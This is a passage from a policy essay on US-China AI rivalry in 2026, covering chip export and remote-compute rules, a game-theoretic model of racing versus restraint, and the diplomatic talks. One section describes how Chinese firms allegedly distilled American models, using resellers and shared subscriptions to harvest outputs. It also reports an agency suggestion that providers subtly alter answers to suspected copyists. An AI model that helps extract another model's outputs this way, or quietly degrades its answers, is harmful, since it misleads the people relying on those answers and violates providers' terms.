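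The November rule covers rented computing power. A Chinese company could previously rent time on American chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without importing anything. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use their chips to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure based on a chip's speed, or roughly 760 H200s.

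That is a low limit. At the practical speed of an H100, 760 chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for California's safety law. The 880,000 chips that BIS had approved could finish it in under four days if someone managed to link them all. Washington was therefore willing, at least on paper, to sell China far more computing power than it now lets a foreign data centre rent out without a licence.

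The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

A scandal explains some of the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If Lutnick did wait for that reason, the wish for good relations delayed a security measure,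 which is what opponents of engagement fear. But Trump was talking about the whole relationship, and nothing he said suggests that the AI talks caused the delay.

Many in Congress want stricter controls. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed that Congress review licences for sales of advanced chips to China.

### Copying by conversation

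On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before Bessent and He Lifeng held their first AI dialogue in New York, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

The agencies accept that distillation is a normal research technique, but they allege that the Chinese companies collected billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models without permission, starting in late 2024 or earlier. American companies restrict access from China, so the Chinese firms allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Moonshot, for example, is said to have used a significant amount of output from Anthropic's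 Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government probably knew about these activities, which is a weaker charge than saying it ordered them. China called the accusation "groundless", Lim and Kok report.

The agencies' account has at least one problem with dates. They say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating R1 and V3 after their first release, so the agencies may have combined several periods. The mistake doesn't refute the general charge, but a Chinese official could use it to dismiss the whole document.

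If the agencies are right, chip controls alone cannot preserve the American lead, because competitors can train on the answers of any model that an American company sells. The risk of copying also makes it harder to trust Chinese testers with access to American models, since someone testing a model for dangerous abilities and someone trying to copy it may both send it thousands of unusual questions and save every answer.

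The agencies' advice could make this worse. They recommend that American companies that suspect distillation "subtly alter responses" to make the copied answers less useful. A Chinese tester mistaken for a copyist would then unknowingly get unreliable results. The company could avoid this by registering the tester's account in advance, but it would still have to trust that the answers would not end up in a training set.

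### Does China think safety is an excuse?

China's Foreign Ministry called the November chip rule "typical economic coercion" that suppressed Chinese high-tech industry, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but in the same statement asked it to settle differences through consultation (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Both ministries accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, and neither mentioned AI safety.

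But the two complaints are easy to confuse. "National security" (国家安全, *guojia anquan*) and "AI safety" (人工智能安全, *rengong zhineng anquan*) both contain the word *anquan*. Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. The stated aim of the November rule gives it reason to worry. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a passage in which officials say they want to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern "to train advanced SI models". This aim applies to models for designing medicines as well as models for breaking into banks.

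The suspicion that safety is a pretext is mostly wrong about the chip controls. Washington began them before the two governments had any talks on AI safety, and it has been fairly open about wanting to stay ahead. The suspicion would be more reasonable if American negotiators proposed limits that fell mainly on China, as Chris McGuire suggested over the summer. A Chinese official would want to know whether such a limit came from a test that American models also had to pass.

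### Why two careful countries might still race

A small example shows why each government might race even if both would be better off slowing down. Suppose each can either race or take care, which means holding back its strongest models until they pass agreed tests. Each country starts with 10 points. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 4 points and the other loses 4. If there is an accident, both lose 10 points, whoever caused it. The chance of an accident is 10% if both take care, 30% if one races and 60% if both race.

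If the United States races alone, it gets its 10 points plus 4 for the lead, minus 3 for the risk of an accident (30% of 10). The other results follow in the same way:

| | China takes care | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US takes care** | US 9, China 9 | US 3, China 11 |
| **US races** | US 11, China 3 | US 4, China 4 |

The United States scores higher by racing, whatever China does. It gets 11 points instead of 9 if China takes care, and 4 instead of 3 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 4 points each, although they could have had 9 each if both had taken care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

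**If each side can detect cheating**, the result can change. Suppose the two countries agree to take care, and that a country which catches the other racing starts to race as well, before it falls behind. A country that cheats then gets 4 points if the other side notices and 11 if it doesn't. If the chance of detection is 50%, cheating yields 7.5 points on average, which is less than the 9 for keeping the agreement. Keeping the agreement is the better choice whenever the chance of detection is above about 29%. Inspectors in this example could therefore miss most cheating and still deter it, which is encouraging for the random chip checks that researchers have proposed.

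Detection makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one, because a government that expects the other to race from the first day will still race. Talks could help by giving each side some reason to expect restraint.

Cheating becomes much more tempting if a government thinks the lead is decisive. Some people believe that the first country to build far more capable AI could dominate the others for decades. If the value of a lead rises from 4 points to 20, a successful cheat gets 27, and the chance of detection has to be above 78% to deter cheating. Only one of the two governments has to believe the lead is decisive, since the other would then have good reason not to trust it.

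The factors in the example matter more than the invented numbers that represent them. A government that thinks accidents are very unlikely has little reason to slow down, however good the inspections are. A government that has just seen a swarm of AI agents break into a company may think accidents are more likely. The example also treats each country as a single player, but American companies race one another too. Manoj Harjani, the Singapore researcher, expects an alert system to do little to reduce competition because "companies on both sides will be pressing for an advantage".

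### Who wants to talk, and why

Bessent thinks the best defence against the "dangerous" Chinese models that he says hackers are using is for American labs to keep their lead. Arguably, that lead also makes the talks possible, because China has more reason to listen when it is behind. Some evidence for this comes from Lizzi Lee, who says Chinese officials became more interested in talks after they began to fear American cyber tools that they could not use themselves.

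But a lead also makes the leader less interested in limits. Suppose the United States were sure of winning the 4-point lead even if both countries raced. It would then score 8 from an open race and only 9 from mutual care, while China would get nothing from the race. An American government this confident might be happy to talk but see little point in holding back.

Some former officials support talks because Washington could learn from them. Jeannette Chu, the senior export-control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said at an event in July that talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She added that it also helps Americans understand Chinese vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them.

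Chu's argument should persuade people who think talks are a favour to China. But it is an awkward argument for safety cooperation, because a Chinese official who reads it will expect American visitors to look for weaknesses. Chinese visitors can learn from the Americans too. Which side gains more probably depends on who has prepared better and on whether they are discussing a general method or a particular system.

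Sceptics worry that China will gain more from cooperation. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding 2026), a Heritage Foundation paper on the May summit, recommends an approach that would limit the AI talks, though it does not discuss them. Harding wants Washington to reject Chinese trade and investment proposals by default unless they pose no security risk or one that it can fully control, and he lists AI among the sensitive industries. He also expects China to keep hacking American infrastructure whatever the leaders agree. He notes that after the Beijing summit, American officials told their whole delegation to throw away anything they had been given or picked up in China. Officials this cautious are unlikely to run Chinese testing software on their own computers.

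Harding's standard, applied to AI safety, would rule out joint work on chips and most shared infrastructure. It would not obviously rule out incident warnings or the exchange of published test methods, because both reveal very little. The fear that know-how will leak is therefore a better reason to choose subjects carefully, as Bucknall and colleagues did, than to refuse to meet.

Other critics fear that American companies will slow down while Chinese companies promise to but don't, and that the American lead will disappear. In the table, this is the outcome where the United States gets 3 points and China gets 11. This is a serious objection to a pause that nobody can verify, but it hardly applies to anything the two governments have agreed so far, since none of it slows companies down.

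In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down for safety, but also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". Eleven days later, he asked the Security Council for narrow agreements that all countries could support. These views can be compatible. Someone who wants more caution might also want a bigger lead, because a developer that is months ahead can spend some of that time on tests without losing its place.

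A slowdown would require China to accept staying behind, and it has no obvious reason to do so. Amodei also runs a company that competes with Chinese developers, who have allegedly copied its models. He may still be right about the danger, but his essay is unlikely to convince anyone in Beijing that a slowdown would be neutral.

George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that China sees a "zero sum" mindset in Washington as the main problem, meaning that Americans treat any Chinese gain as their own loss. China's official account of the May summit also referred to preventing a zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game, the two scores always add up to the same total. In the table, they add up to 18 if both countries take care and only 8 if both race, so the countries can gain together and the Chinese complaint has some merit.

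But the complaint is incomplete, because a country can understand that both sides would gain from restraint and still race if it doesn't trust the other to hold back. China also competes hard. It is building its own chip industry and has used its control of rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need, as leverage in trade disputes. Even if Washington changed its tone, each side would still need a way to check what the other is doing.

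### What the public thinks

Polls suggest that Chinese people are much more optimistic about AI than Americans. In 2024 Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos interviewed people online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the overall population, so the real gap may be different.

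Despite their worry, most Americans favor safety rules over racing to develop AI. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

These questions are weak evidence of how people would view a deal with a rival. An American who wants domestic safety rules may still oppose sharing test methods with China, and a Chinese person who likes AI products may still worry about loss of control. Both polls also predate Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in. Still, they suggest that an American president could agree to modest safeguards without defying public opinion.

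### Talks and pressure in the same week

The US and China kept talking in 2026 despite at least two disputes that might have stopped the talks. The New York meeting went ahead twelve days after the distillation charge, and Trump met Xi in Shenzhen three days after the chip rule. The day before the Shenzhen meeting, and a day after Chinese ministries protested, Xi called on Asia-Pacific countries to coordinate more closely on AI (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). After the leaders met, Bessent described an understanding on military AI.

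Rivalry and cooperation also coexisted in the Biden years. Export controls had been in force for more than a year before the Geneva meeting and for two years before the nuclear statement. No particular chip rule ended the Geneva channel.

Rivalry and cooperation can clearly coexist, but this finding is weaker than it sounds because the talks have required so little of either side. Neither government would have more chips or customers if it refused to set up an incident channel. The table in the example doesn't cover a warning line, because each country can race as hard as it likes and still want to know that an attack was an accident. The two governments have never tried an agreement to hold back a powerful model, so the record does not show whether one would survive a new round of export controls.

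The leaders also avoided conflict partly by not discussing Nvidia. American officials said before the Shenzhen meeting that Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia with Xi, and Bessent confirmed afterwards that the spying allegations about the company had not come up. This worked for a one-hour meeting but would be harder in a working group on testing, where someone would soon ask which chips the models ran on and whose models' outputs they had been trained on.

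The pressure may also have done harm that is hard to see. The AI round due in November has no published result. The chip rule could be one reason, but busy trade officials and the summit itself are equally plausible. China's Commerce Ministry, which placed the AI talks under the trade consultations, also threatened countermeasures. It could suspend the AI Dialogue with almost no harm to Chinese industry, which makes suspension a tempting countermeasure.

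The tariff truce ends on 10 January 2027, and the 90-day period for existing data centres runs out in mid-February. If Washington then cuts off Chinese companies that rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore, a threat that has so far existed only on paper will become a real loss of computing power.
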